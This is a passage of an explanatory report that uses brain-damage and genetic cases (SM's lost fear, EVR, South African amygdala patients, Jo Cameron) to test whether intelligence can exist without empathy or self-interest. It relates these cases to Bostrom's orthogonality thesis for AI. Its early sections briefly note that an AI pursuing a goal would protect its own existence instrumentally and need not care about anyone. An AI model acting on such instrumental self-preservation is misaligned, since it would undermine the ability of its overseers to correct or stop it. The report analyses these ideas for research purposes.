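# What human differences in emotion and motivation show about whether intelligence can exist without empathy or self-interest

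## The question, and four meanings of "separable"

Psychologists and neurologists have long studied people whose emotions or motives are very unusual but whose intelligence is not. Some feel almost no fear. Some understand other people well but do not care what happens to them. Others donate a kidney to a stranger, or spend their lives on a scientific problem with little thought for money or safety. These people also interest philosophers and AI researchers. If a human can be intelligent without empathy, or without much self-interest, then perhaps an artificial system could be too, and it would matter a good deal which of the two it lacked.

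Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from this material. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Pinker sees the human appetite for power as inherited from evolution and not something that intelligence alone brings, so an AI need not want to dominate anyone. The neuroscientist Zador and the computer scientist LeCun take the same view in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). The AI safety researcher Byrnes, in *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, points instead to sociopaths and concludes that an AI need not care about anyone. Crable does the same in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article on neuroscientists' work at the University of Southern California.

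Both conclusions could be true of the same machine. Both also rest on the same kind of inference, that because some people have intelligence without a particular motive or feeling, machines could too. The strength of that inference depends on what "without" and "could" mean, which writers on both sides tend to leave vague.

### The terms

*Intelligence* here means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many domains. In studies of people, the word usually means what IQ tests measure, which is narrower. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), the philosophical paper behind much of this debate, uses it for skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) takes general intelligence to be the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere,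 Richardson and colleagues, 2026) counts learning, memory and inference as intelligence and treats preferences about how the world turns out separately.

One version of the question is whether a mind can be intelligent without any goals, and the answer depends on which of these definitions we use. If intelligence is skill at reaching goals, a mind needs some goal to use that skill, though it can be any goal. Under Fornasiere and colleagues' definition, a mind could be highly intelligent and want nothing.

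A *drive* is a standing disposition to seek or avoid something for its own sake, such as hunger. An *emotion* is a briefer response of body, feeling and readiness to act. When a car swerves towards the kerb, for example, a pedestrian's heart jumps and they step back. Someone who never felt that jolt might still want to stay alive, and so look both ways before crossing. Losing an emotion is therefore not the same as losing the drive that usually accompanies it.

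*Self-interest* means valuing one's own survival, comfort, resources or standing for its own sake. A woman who asks for a pay rise because she wants a nicer flat acts from self-interest. A surgeon who goes to bed early so that her hands will be steady for tomorrow's patient also looks after herself, but not out of self-interest in this sense.

The surgeon's case depends on a distinction used throughout the literature between *final goals*, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and *instrumental goals*, which it pursues because they help with something else. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* illustrates the distinction with a man held at gunpoint. His final goal is to avoid being shot, so his instrumental goals temporarily become whatever the gunman wants, down to the smallest detail, while his intelligence stays the same.

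Bostrom applies the distinction to survival. An agent whose goal lies in the future has a reason to stay around to pursue it, so under a fairly wide range of conditions it would protect itself even if it placed no final value on its own existence. He also objects to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's term for such instrumental goals, "drives", because the word suggests an inner pull that willpower might resist. Most people file their tax returns, for example, without having a drive to do so. In humans, conduct alone seldom reveals whether the goal behind it is final or instrumental. A man might guard his savings because he loves comfort or because he wants to fund a laboratory.

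*Empathy* covers two abilities, which *The Effect of High-Definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, a study of brain stimulation, describes as "I understand what you feel" and "I feel what you feel". Suppose a friend takes a phone call and her face falls. Working out that she has had bad news is *cognitive empathy*. A good card player reads an opponent in the same way, without any kindness. If your own spirits sink too, that is *affective empathy*, which psychologists also call emotional empathy. *Empathic disequilibrium in two different measures of empathy predicts autism traits* explains that affective empathy can take more than one form. *Concern* includes wanting the friend to fare better, whereas *personal distress* is your own discomfort at the scene, which may just make you want to leave the room.

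Researchers differ on where to draw the line between cognitive and emotional empathy. The brain-stimulation study classifies recognising emotions as emotional empathy, while *Empathic disequilibrium* classifies it as cognitive. This report treats it as cognitive, because a person can recognise a feeling without having it.

### Four claims in one word

When someone asserts that intelligence and empathy are separable, the assertion may be any of four. They need different evidence.

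*Conceptual* separability means only that the combination is coherent, even if no actual person fits it. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he always chooses agony on a coming Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could be a superb planner, and the description of him contains no contradiction.

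Two traits are *statistically* separable if they do not correlate across people, so that knowing a person's score on one does not help predict the other. This describes a particular population and depends on how much its members vary. Healthy students, for example, differ very little in how much oxygen their blood carries, and those small differences presumably do not predict their exam marks, but any of the students would soon stop thinking without oxygen. One trait can therefore depend completely on another even when the correlation between them is near zero. Two traits can also correlate without either depending on the other, for instance because good schooling improves both.

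*Causal* separability is the claim that one capacity keeps working when the other is gone. The best evidence for it comes from injury, disease, and experiments that interfere with the brain. *Developmental* separability is the stronger claim that a mind could have grown up without the missing capacity. Beethoven kept composing after he lost his hearing, but this doesn't show that a child born deaf could have written his late quartets.

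The case of a neurological patient known as EVR may support one of these claims without supporting another. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) retell his history in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* He was happily married, a father of two and a leader in his community when surgeons removed a large tumour from the underside of his frontal lobes. The operation left damage on both sides of his brain. His personality changed profoundly and he lost his respect for social conventions, yet he belongs to a line of patients whose intelligence and memory were well preserved. If the tests are right, his case supports the causal claim, at least for whatever part of his social feeling he lost. It doesn't support the developmental claim, because he learned to speak, reason, work and deal with people over decades when his feelings were intact, and he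 may have kept what he learned from them. His case has no bearing on the statistical claim, because a single case can't show a correlation across people.

The ages at which capacities appear in childhood don't settle the developmental question. *Empathic disequilibrium* reports that affective empathy appears very early and stays fairly stable through life, while cognitive empathy keeps growing through childhood and adolescence. This pattern is equally consistent with the two developing independently and with cognitive empathy depending on affective empathy. For example, children might learn to read faces because other people's distress already troubles them. Only evidence from people who lacked a capacity from the start can distinguish these possibilities, and even that evidence is limited because their parents and teachers had the capacity.

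For artificial systems the developmental claim arguably matters most. Nobody proposes to build a machine with ordinary human feelings and then cut them out.

### The orthogonality thesis, and what one person can prove

Bostrom gave the general claim its standard form, the *orthogonality thesis*. He describes intelligence and an agent's final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". For example, a highly intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island.

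He allows that a very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that can alter itself and strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is logically possible, so giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal could still be very hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build one.

Armstrong says that the thesis "taken literally, is false", and defends a narrower version. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they would cripple any agent that had them. In one of his examples, the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. He argues that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with almost any other final goal, but he does not try to show that goals and intelligence would vary freely as an agent develops.

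Armstrong uses human cases to argue that if even one person has ever had a desire, however niche or bizarre, we could run an AI with the same goal, provided that we can build human-level AI at all. One case is logically enough, because a single intelligent being without compassion refutes the claim that "no intelligent being lacks compassion", however rare such beings are. Armstrong himself calls the step from person to machine a reasonable assumption. It follows directly if the machine is a digital copy of that person's brain, and less directly the more the machine's design differs from a brain.

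To estimate how likely a combination of traits is, we need to know what share of the minds produced by a given process have it. A single remarkable patient cannot tell us this, because we do not know how many people lack the combination, and journals reported his case because it was unusual. Even a reliable rate for humans would not carry over to AI systems, because it would reflect human genes and childhoods, and engineers make AI systems by other means. Armstrong accepts this limit. He expects designers to aim for a narrow range of possible goals, and thinks the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

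His opening example shows how easily the two kinds of claim are confused. He observes that scientists have ranged from the humanitarian (Darwin) through the vindictive (Newton) to the evil (Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme), which hints that high intelligence has no strong influence on ethics. The list shows that very clever people can have very different morals, but because it is hand-picked, it can't show whether intelligence *tends* to go with decency. All these men also presumably wanted food, safety and recognition like everyone else, so we can learn little from their differences about minds that want none of those things.

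Finding a combination of traits in humans proves that it is possible, but not finding it doesn't prove that it is impossible, and this asymmetry favours the thesis. Bostrom asks the reader to picture the space of all possible minds, in which humans form a cluster so small and tight that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are near neighbours. A combination that never occurs in the cluster may still exist elsewhere in that space. Failing to find an intelligent human with no self-interest would therefore not show that such a mind cannot exist.

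Human cases also bear on the thesis less directly than its defenders sometimes suppose, because Bostrom's claim is about final goals and much of the clinical evidence is about emotions. A woman who feels no fear may have the same final goals as her neighbours, including survival. Her case is evidence about how people pursue goals, and only indirectly about which goals an intelligent being can have.

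### Dissociations and how they mislead

Neuropsychologists infer the structure of the mind from *dissociations*, cases in which one capacity is impaired or absent while another is intact. In a *single dissociation*, a patient fails at task A but manages task B. The two tasks may depend on different machinery, or A may just be harder, so that any injury to a resource they share affects A first. A *double dissociation* adds a patient who manages A but fails at B, and difficulty alone cannot explain both patients.

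*Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population*, a narrative review, describes such a pair: people with psychopathy may have trouble with affective but not cognitive empathy, and people with autism may show the reverse. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from comparing whole diagnostic groups, which differ in many other ways. *Cognitive and Affective Perspective-Taking* describes two closely related abilities, working out what others think and working out what they feel, as only partly dissociable. Brain imaging shows that some regions are active in both and others in only one. Patients with a degenerative disease of the frontal and temporal lobes lose the two abilities unequally, which is weaker evidence of separability than losing one while the other stays intact.

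The way abilities are labelled can also make them seem dissociated when the data do not show that they are. *Intersections and Divergences Between Empathizing and Mentalizing* describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, who missed the feeling behind an ironic remark. The paper cites this as support for the hypothesis that the region is necessary for affective empathy but not for cognitive empathy. But by the definitions above, failing to work out what someone else feels is a failure of cognitive empathy, and it does not show what the patients themselves felt.

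The study by Scheffer and colleagues illustrates three more common traps. They recruited 13 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 13 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 with none. Earlier research had found that people with ventromedial damage were poor at reading other people's emotions, and Scheffer and colleagues suspected that they might also be less willing to try. On each of 40 trials, participants chose between two decks of cards and then saw a photograph of a refugee child. One deck told them to attend to the child's feelings, and the other told them to describe the child's outward appearance. The ventromedial group chose the feelings deck 47% of the time, compared with 44% for those with other damage and 37% for the healthy group. In a second task, participants could report either their own reaction to a picture or another person's, and all three groups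 chose the other person about a third of the time. At first sight, the motivation to empathise seems to survive an injury that impairs the ability.

Partial damage is one reason for caution. Only 6 of the 13 patients had lesions on both sides of the brain. The other 7 kept the region intact on one side, which may have been enough. Similarly, a patient who has lost most of an emotion and still scores well on an intelligence test shows that intelligence can exist with little of that emotion, not that it can exist with none. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest difference between them.

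In *compensation*, other abilities take over the work of the missing one. The patients had been injured 24 years earlier on average, which is ample time to learn by rule what they once did by feeling, for instance that a decent person asks how a refugee child feels. They may have done so, but this is an inference from the dates, and their choices cannot confirm or refute it. Byrnes mentions people who plan and live independently although they lack a whole hemisphere of the cortex, or the cerebellum, and he takes them as evidence that general intelligence does not need every part of the brain. They may equally be evidence that a growing brain can reassign the work of a missing part, in which case intelligence still needs that work to be done somewhere in the brain.

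Lastly, *a test may miss the deficit*. Scheffer and colleagues limit their conclusion to a laboratory task and note that patients like these have real trouble with empathy in daily life. Choosing a deck in a computer survey requires no sacrifice, and nobody in the room needs help. Tests can also err in the other direction. *Cognitive and Affective Perspective-Taking* warns that a task that relies heavily on planning and attention may make a patient look deficient in empathy when the problem is something else. Intelligence tests can also miss a deficit, which matters for whether intelligence needs emotion or drive. The examiner supplies the problem, the instructions and the reason to begin, so a person who has difficulty deciding which problems are worth their time could still score well.

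## Patients who lost fear or social feeling after brain damage

Much of what neurologists know about intelligence without emotion comes from people with damage to the amygdala, an almond-shaped cluster of cells deep inside each temporal lobe, or to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that EVR's operation damaged. These people can score normally on intelligence tests while behaving in ways that baffle those around them. What they have lost, and how much the loss disrupts their lives, varies a good deal from patient to patient.

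### SM and the loss of fear

SM is a woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited condition in which parts of the brain slowly harden with calcium. The disease has damaged her amygdala on both sides. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes her at age 44. Her IQ, memory, language and perception were all in the normal range, and her results had been stable for twenty years.

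The researchers tried to frighten SM with live snakes and spiders, a haunted house, and scary films. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them, but in an exotic pet shop she went straight to the snakes, held one for over three minutes, and asked 15 times whether she could touch a bigger and more dangerous one. They had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. In a haunted house at Halloween, she led five strangers through the dark corridors, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters, and scared one of them by poking it in the head. She reported no fear there, only the kind of excitement she gets on a rollercoaster. Ten scary film clips entertained her, while other clips made her laugh or shout in disgust. She said most people would find the scary clips frightening, so she knew what fear was and when other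 people would feel it.

For three months SM also carried a small computer that prompted her three times a day to rate how strongly she felt each of 50 emotions. She consistently gave "afraid", "scared", "nervous" and "fearful" the lowest score, but recorded every other basic emotion many times. She gave "guilty" and "ashamed" the lowest score too, so her loss may not be quite as confined to fear as Feinstein and colleagues conclude. No healthy volunteers kept the same diary, so it is hard to know how unusual those two scores are.

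Robbers have held SM up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, she nearly died in an act of domestic violence, and people have threatened to kill her more than once. She remembers being upset and angry, but not afraid. Feinstein and colleagues think she got into some of these situations because she has trouble noticing threats and learning to avoid them, and they conclude that the amygdala is indispensable for survival. That conclusion may be too strong. SM lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, where people who feel fear are presumably robbed too, and one case can't show how much of the danger came from her brain damage and how much from where she lives. Two psychologists who interviewed her without knowing about her condition thought she was resilient and even heroic.

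SM has not lost all capacity for fear. In 2013 a team at the University of Iowa had her and two other patients with damage to both amygdalas take one deep breath of air that was 35% carbon dioxide. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) reports that they gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they described a panic that was completely new to them. This surprised one of the researchers, Wemmie, who had found that in mice the amygdala detects carbon dioxide directly and produces fear. Feinstein and colleagues had predicted something like it two years earlier. On their account, the amygdala connects the sight or sound of an outside threat to the body's fear response, but the brainstem can start the same response by itself when the threat comes from inside the body.

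SM's case shows that a woman of ordinary intelligence can live for decades with almost no fear of the dangers around her, though it isn't an example of a mind that cannot feel fear. Her struggle with the mask also suggests that her drive to stay alive was intact, even though the fear that usually supports it was mostly missing.

### The South African patients

Other people with Urbach-Wiethe disease are quite unlike SM. The social neuroscientist Jack van Honk and his colleagues have spent two decades studying patients in Namaqualand, a dry region of South Africa with the largest known cluster of cases. In these patients, the calcium has damaged only the basolateral amygdala, which helps rats weigh outcomes, and spared the central-medial amygdala, which produces quick defensive reactions such as freezing. According to Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters* (2026), the team expected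 these patients to be fearless but found heightened fear responses and high rates of anxiety. The review *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that half of the amygdala patients in the literature, unlike SM, recognise fear in other people normally.

Five women from this cluster have taken part in most of the recent experiments. Their IQ scores range from 84 to 98. Their average is 89, and the average for a comparison group from the same area is 88. This local comparison is more reliable than Western norms because schooling in the area is limited and the tests had to be translated into a regional dialect of Afrikaans.

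Several of the experiments use a *trust game*. One player decides how much money to send to a partner, the experimenter triples it, and the partner decides how much to send back. Van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues, in *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, reported that three of the women sent twice as much as healthy players did in a single-round version, although they expected no more in return. Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues (2019), in *The human basolateral amygdala is indispensable for social experiential learning*, then had all five play 52 rounds with two partners, one generous and one selfish. Healthy players learned to send more to the generous partner, averaging 7.5 units out of a possible 10, compared with 4.1 to the selfish one. The patients sent both partners about the same amount, averaging 5.3 units to the generous one and 5.2 to the selfish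 one.

The patients could apparently tell the generous partner from the selfish one. Near the end, they rated their trust in the generous partner at 63 out of 100 and in the selfish one at 35. This result is fragile because there were only five patients and their ratings varied widely. Higher ratings went with higher investments in healthy players, but not in the patients. The five women also played a raffle with the same odds and no partner. They learned to buy more tickets for the box that paid, but they didn't learn to avoid the box that lost them money.

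Their moral judgements are unusual too. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (2022), van Honk, Terburg and colleagues gave the five women and 11 healthy people 50 short dilemmas. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone flips a switch that sends it towards one person. Every healthy participant would flip the switch, and none of the patients would. In another dilemma, a vaccine test would kill one person and save millions. All but one of the healthy group would go ahead, and again none of the patients would. The two groups answered alike on dilemmas with no moral content and on moral ones where nobody had to die.

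Van Honk and colleagues describe these refusals as irrational, but many moral philosophers would also refuse to kill one person to save five, so refusal alone is not a sign of damage. The women's answers were odd in how little they depended on the number of lives at stake. The women understood what would happen. Four of the five said they couldn't make the sacrifice because it was too distressing, or "hurts too much", so the damage had not made them unfeeling. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex seems to have the opposite effect on moral judgement. Koenigs, Young and colleagues, in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, found that six such patients were abnormally willing to accept harm to one person for a better total outcome.

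In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) asked the five South African women and 16 healthy people to divide money between themselves and eight people they knew, from their closest friend or relative to a near stranger. Both groups gave less to more distant recipients, but the women gave less overall and their giving fell faster with distance. This contrasts with the evidence so far, which suggests that the women are, if anything, kinder than average. Since November 2025 the same researchers have also had the women squeeze a handle to earn money for other people, without having to give up any of their own. Healthy people squeeze harder for those they love, but Nautilus reports that the women squeezed just as hard for strangers. These results are not yet published.

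Kalenscher tries to reconcile these results in Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*. He argues that the basolateral amygdala helps people weigh their own interests against other people's in a particular situation, rather than making them generous or selfish. Without it, he says, they fall back on simple defaults, such as trusting a partner, never harming anyone, or keeping the money unless the other person is very close. The account fits the results, but it is easy to choose a different default for each game after seeing how patients played. Predicting which default a new task will bring out would be a better test. The psychologist Elizabeth Phelps, who isn't part of the project, told Nautilus that she finds the wider theory intriguing but not yet entirely convincing.

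At least one of these women manages well outside the laboratory. Maria, aged 47, has a job, runs a household, has raised two sons and was recently looking after two orphaned children.

### EVR's test scores and his life

The effects of damage to the front of the brain can be easy to miss at first. After an iron rod went through the railway foreman Phineas Gage's head in 1848, a local newspaper reported that he was "in full possession of his reason", as Loring and Meador recount in a chapter on classic cases. He later became famous because his character changed.

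The neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published EVR's case in 1985. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible, at home and at work, until his operation at 35. The best evidence of his ability before the operation is that he had been a good student and had risen to chief accountant of a building firm. Afterwards he scored in the superior range on a standard IQ test. Modern tests misled his doctors, who found no sign that brain damage was to blame for his difficulties and attributed them to problems of emotional and psychological adjustment that psychotherapy could treat.

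Meanwhile, he went into business with a man of doubtful reputation, against the advice of people who knew him, and lost his savings. He found other jobs and lost them because he was late and disorganised. His marriage of 17 years ended, and he soon married again, also against advice, and divorced again within about two years. Small decisions could take him hours. To choose a restaurant, he would compare the menus, the seating and the atmosphere, drive past to see how busy each place was, and still be unable to decide. But he started plenty of things, unlike people with auto-activation deficit, who hardly act or think unless someone prompts them.

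In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how people behave or could no longer predict the consequences of his choices. They gave him social problems on paper and asked him to suggest solutions, predict consequences, plan the steps towards a social goal, and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people or better. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, whose history closely matches EVR's. After listing many sensible options, Elliot said he still wouldn't know what to do.

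Here too the examiner chose the problems, and EVR faced no consequences for wrong answers. In real life he had to notice problems himself, stop deliberating at some point, and live with the results. Even so, the study rules out the simplest explanation of his troubles, that he lacked the relevant knowledge, because he could use that knowledge when someone asked.

A later experiment suggests that his business might have failed because he trusted people too much. In *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, patients with ventromedial damage seemed more trusting than other players, perhaps because they didn't anticipate how bad a betrayal would feel. An earlier study found no difference, but its players could only choose to trust or not, which may have been too crude a measure to detect one.

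### Damage in infancy

EVR had 35 years of normal feeling to learn from. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues at Iowa described two young adults who had no such history. A vehicle ran over the woman when she was 15 months old, and the man had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents and had normal intelligence scores.

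Their behaviour was worse than EVR's. The woman stole and lied, couldn't keep a job, made no plans and never showed remorse. She had a baby and was dangerously insensitive to its needs. She showed little sign of empathy for anyone. The man had a similar history of theft, broken obligations and carelessness about the future. Unlike EVR, they both reasoned like young children about moral dilemmas, focusing mostly on how to avoid punishment. EVR seems to have kept knowledge of right and wrong that these two never acquired.

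Similarly, the review *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to this region before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated correction.

The Iowa pair are among the best human evidence on whether intelligence can develop without social feeling, because both developed ordinary test intelligence even though they seem to have had little social feeling from the start. The evidence is limited because there were only two of them, the man's damage was on one side of the brain, and both could feel anger and pleasure, so they lacked only some emotions. They did not develop moral understanding, which suggests that children may need certain feelings to learn some things that adults can later know without them.

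### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation of cases like EVR's is the *somatic marker hypothesis*, "somatic" meaning of the body. It runs as follows.

1. Something good or bad happens, and the body reacts. A man lends money to a charming acquaintance, never sees it again, and his stomach turns.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily reaction.
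3. When a similar situation comes up, the link brings back a faint version of the reaction, either in the body itself or as a simulation of it in the brain.
4. The returning feeling marks the option as bad, whether or not the man is conscious of it.
5. He drops that option early and reasons about the few that remain.

On this view, the second or third step no longer works in EVR. He can list the options and their consequences, but no option feels better or worse to him than another. So he may compare restaurants all afternoon, or choose a business partner his friends can see is a bad risk.

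To test the idea, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised the Iowa Gambling Task in 1994. The player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and turns over 100 cards one at a time from whichever decks they like. Every card wins money, and some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know in advance how the decks differ or when the game will end.

| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in every 10 cards | Result over 10 cards |
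|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | $250 lost |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | $250 lost |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | $250 gained |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | $250 gained |

Ten cards from deck A bring $1,000 in winnings and $1,250 in penalties, an average loss of $25 a card. Ten from deck C bring $500 in winnings and $250 in penalties, an average gain of $25 a card. Over 100 cards, a player who chose only from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the original stake, while one who chose only from C and D would gain $2,500. But A and B look better at first, because their wins are twice as large and their penalties take a while to add up.

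Healthy players tried all four decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage, including EVR, kept going back to A and B. The researchers also measured how much the players sweated, a sign of bodily arousal. Both groups sweated more after a win or a loss. With experience, healthy players also began to sweat *before* taking a card from a bad deck, but the patients did not.

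In 1997 Bechara and colleagues stopped the game at intervals and asked players what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to avoid the risky decks, and to sweat before choosing from them, when they could not yet say which decks were bad. Three of the ten healthy players never worked out the rules but still chose well, while three of the six patients worked them out and still chose badly. This looked like strong support for the hypothesis, since feeling seemed to guide choices before knowledge did, and knowledge without feeling seemed to be of little use.

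### What the players knew

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the first half of that conclusion in 2004. They suspected that the questions had been too vague, because a player asked to "tell me all you know about what is going on" may keep a half-formed opinion to himself. They ran the same game with 20 healthy people and asked specific questions, such as how good each deck was on a scale from −10 to +10 and how much the player expected to win or lose with it. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and they often knew this before they consistently acted on it.

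If players know which decks are bad, an unconscious bodily signal isn't needed to explain why they avoid them. They may sweat because they know they are about to take a risk.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in 2005 that emotion could influence a choice whether or not the player consciously knows which decks are better. They added that some patients knew the rules and still chose badly, which shows that knowledge isn't always enough. The reply saves the hypothesis, but it gives up the striking part of the 1997 result, which was that players seemed to choose well before they knew which decks were better.

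Other findings raise doubts about whether a missing gut feeling explains the patients' failure. In the standard game the bad decks pay well before the heavy losses come, so a player has to form a preference and then reverse it. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came at the start, and patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore fail the standard game because they have trouble changing their minds. Heims and colleagues (2004) tested people with a disease that disrupts bodily responses, and they played the game normally. Damasio can answer that the brain can simulate a bodily reaction that never occurs, but this makes his hypothesis much harder to refute.

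The best-supported claim is the more modest one, that people with ventromedial damage can know which option is better and still fail to choose it. The South African women who rated one partner as more trustworthy but paid both the same seem to have a related problem. It is still unclear whether a missing feeling causes the problem.

### Pessoa's case against two systems

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues in *On the relationship between emotion and cognition* (2008) that the brain has no separate systems for emotion and intelligence. This section has so far treated them as two things, one of which an injury might remove, but Pessoa thinks this is a mistake.

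Pessoa argues that it makes little sense to call any single brain region emotional or cognitive. The amygdala, supposedly a centre of emotion, also affects what people attend to and remember. Parts of the outer prefrontal cortex, which textbooks associate with reasoning, are involved in emotion and in controlling it. The amygdala also has connections to a very large part of the cortex, which makes it more like a junction than a self-contained module. He also argues that complex behaviour comes from networks of regions that form and dissolve as the task changes, with each region belonging to many networks.

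The South African patients support Pessoa to some extent. Damage to a supposed fear centre left them anxious and impaired how they learn about other people, which is surely part of thinking. But this doesn't show that emotion and intelligence are inseparable, since two abilities can depend on the same brain network and one can still fail while the other works. SM lost most of her fear and kept her IQ, and a theory of integrated networks has to allow for that. Pessoa's argument is stronger against the idea that someone could remove emotion as a whole and leave reason unchanged, which is far from what happened to any of these patients.

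### Which kind of intelligence survived

Intelligence as measured by IQ tests survived in every patient described here, including the two injured as infants. People who say that intelligence does not need fear or social feeling usually mean intelligence in this sense, and the evidence supports them, at least for the particular feelings these patients lost.

When Damasio says that reason needs emotion, he is using "reason" more broadly, to mean the ability to run a life, which includes noticing which problems matter, ending a deliberation and learning from a bad result. EVR was badly impaired by that standard. Pessoa's view also fits this broader meaning, because handling a real situation draws on attention, memory, value and feeling together, while a test item isolates a small part of that work.

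These losses do not always make people worse at managing their lives, however. Maria copes well, and SM's troubles come partly from her neighbourhood. The effect on practical competence seems to depend on which feeling a person has lost, how early they lost it, and how much help they have. EVR had the highest test scores but managed his affairs far worse than Maria.

EVR's case is hard to use as support for the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense includes choosing effective means to one's ends, which EVR could do in tests but not reliably in life. As far as anyone can tell, his final goals stayed ordinary. He still wanted a job, a business and a marriage, but he had become bad at getting and keeping them. Philosophers have also cited patients like him in debates about whether someone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling any motivation to avoid it.

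## People with little distress, and people with little drive

Two very different conditions can make a person look placid. Some people rarely feel pain, worry or sadness, but still hold jobs, raise children and make plans. Others no longer start anything on their own after damage deep in the brain, although they can still reason and remember when asked. People who assume that we act mainly to escape discomfort can easily confuse the two, because they would expect someone without discomfort to do little.

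### Jo Cameron

A 66-year-old woman from the Scottish Highlands had a small bone removed from the base of her thumb, which is usually very painful afterwards. She rated her pain at 0 out of 10 until she went home the next day, and her only painkiller after surgery was paracetamol. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her, but she later told reporters that she was Jo Cameron, a retired teacher.

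Her doctors discovered that she had had painless injuries throughout her life. She had taken no painkillers when she broke a wrist or needed stitches, and she often noticed a burn only when she smelled it. The year before, surgeons had replaced a badly worn hip that had never hurt. Very hot Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow" in the mouth. At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also reported that she had long had memory lapses, such as losing a word in mid-sentence or forgetting where she had put her keys.

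The explanation involves *anandamide*, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. An enzyme called FAAH normally breaks it down, and Cameron has two genetic changes that leave her with less working FAAH. One is a common variant of the FAAH gene, found in about a quarter of all copies, which makes the enzyme less active. The other is a rare deletion of about 8,000 letters of DNA from a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT, on one copy of chromosome 1. Her blood anandamide level was 70% higher than the average of four comparison people, and two related substances were at about three times the normal level. Her son has the deletion but not the common variant, and is only partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter don't have the deletion and feel pain normally.

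FAAH-OUT does not seem to code for a protein, so it was unclear at first how losing part of it could affect the enzyme. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, cut the same stretch out of one chromosome copy in human kidney cells, and the activity of the FAAH gene fell by about half, probably for two reasons. The missing stretch contains a short sequence that boosts FAAH. Losing the stretch also makes FAAH-OUT less active, and the cell then attaches more chemical tags to the part of the FAAH gene that switches it on. These tags tend to keep a gene off. The tagged share rose from about 40% to about 65%.

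It is less clear which of these changes keeps Cameron calm. Mikaeili and colleagues grew cells from her skin and found more than 1,100 genes that were at least twice as active, or less than half as active, as in cells from four healthy women. One was the gene for BDNF, a growth factor that may lift mood, which was ten times as active as normal. But these were skin cells, not brain cells, and in a list that long it is easy to find some gene that fits a person's temperament. The link between FAAH and anxiety has better support, because both mice and people with the common variant tend to be less anxious. Drugs that block the enzyme have so far failed as painkillers in clinical trials. This may be because Cameron has had low FAAH from birth, or because her missing stretch of DNA has effects that the drugs don't reproduce.

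Cameron taught for a living and brought up two children. Her career is the main public evidence of her intelligence, and it is less precise evidence than the test scores of the patients with brain damage. But her case is more useful than theirs for the developmental question, because she inherited these changes. She did not learn to run her life with ordinary pain and anxiety and then lose them. Her distress is very low, though perhaps not absent. She once rated her pain at 1 out of 10 after the hip operation, and in sensory tests she was less sensitive to painful heat than other people.

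Her condition let her joints wear out without the usual warning. Unlike SM, who walked up to dangerous animals, Cameron seems mostly to overlook damage to her own body. She still went to a surgeon about her thumb, which had become deformed and hard to use. Presumably she wanted a working hand even without pain to prompt her.

### H.M.'s hunger and pain

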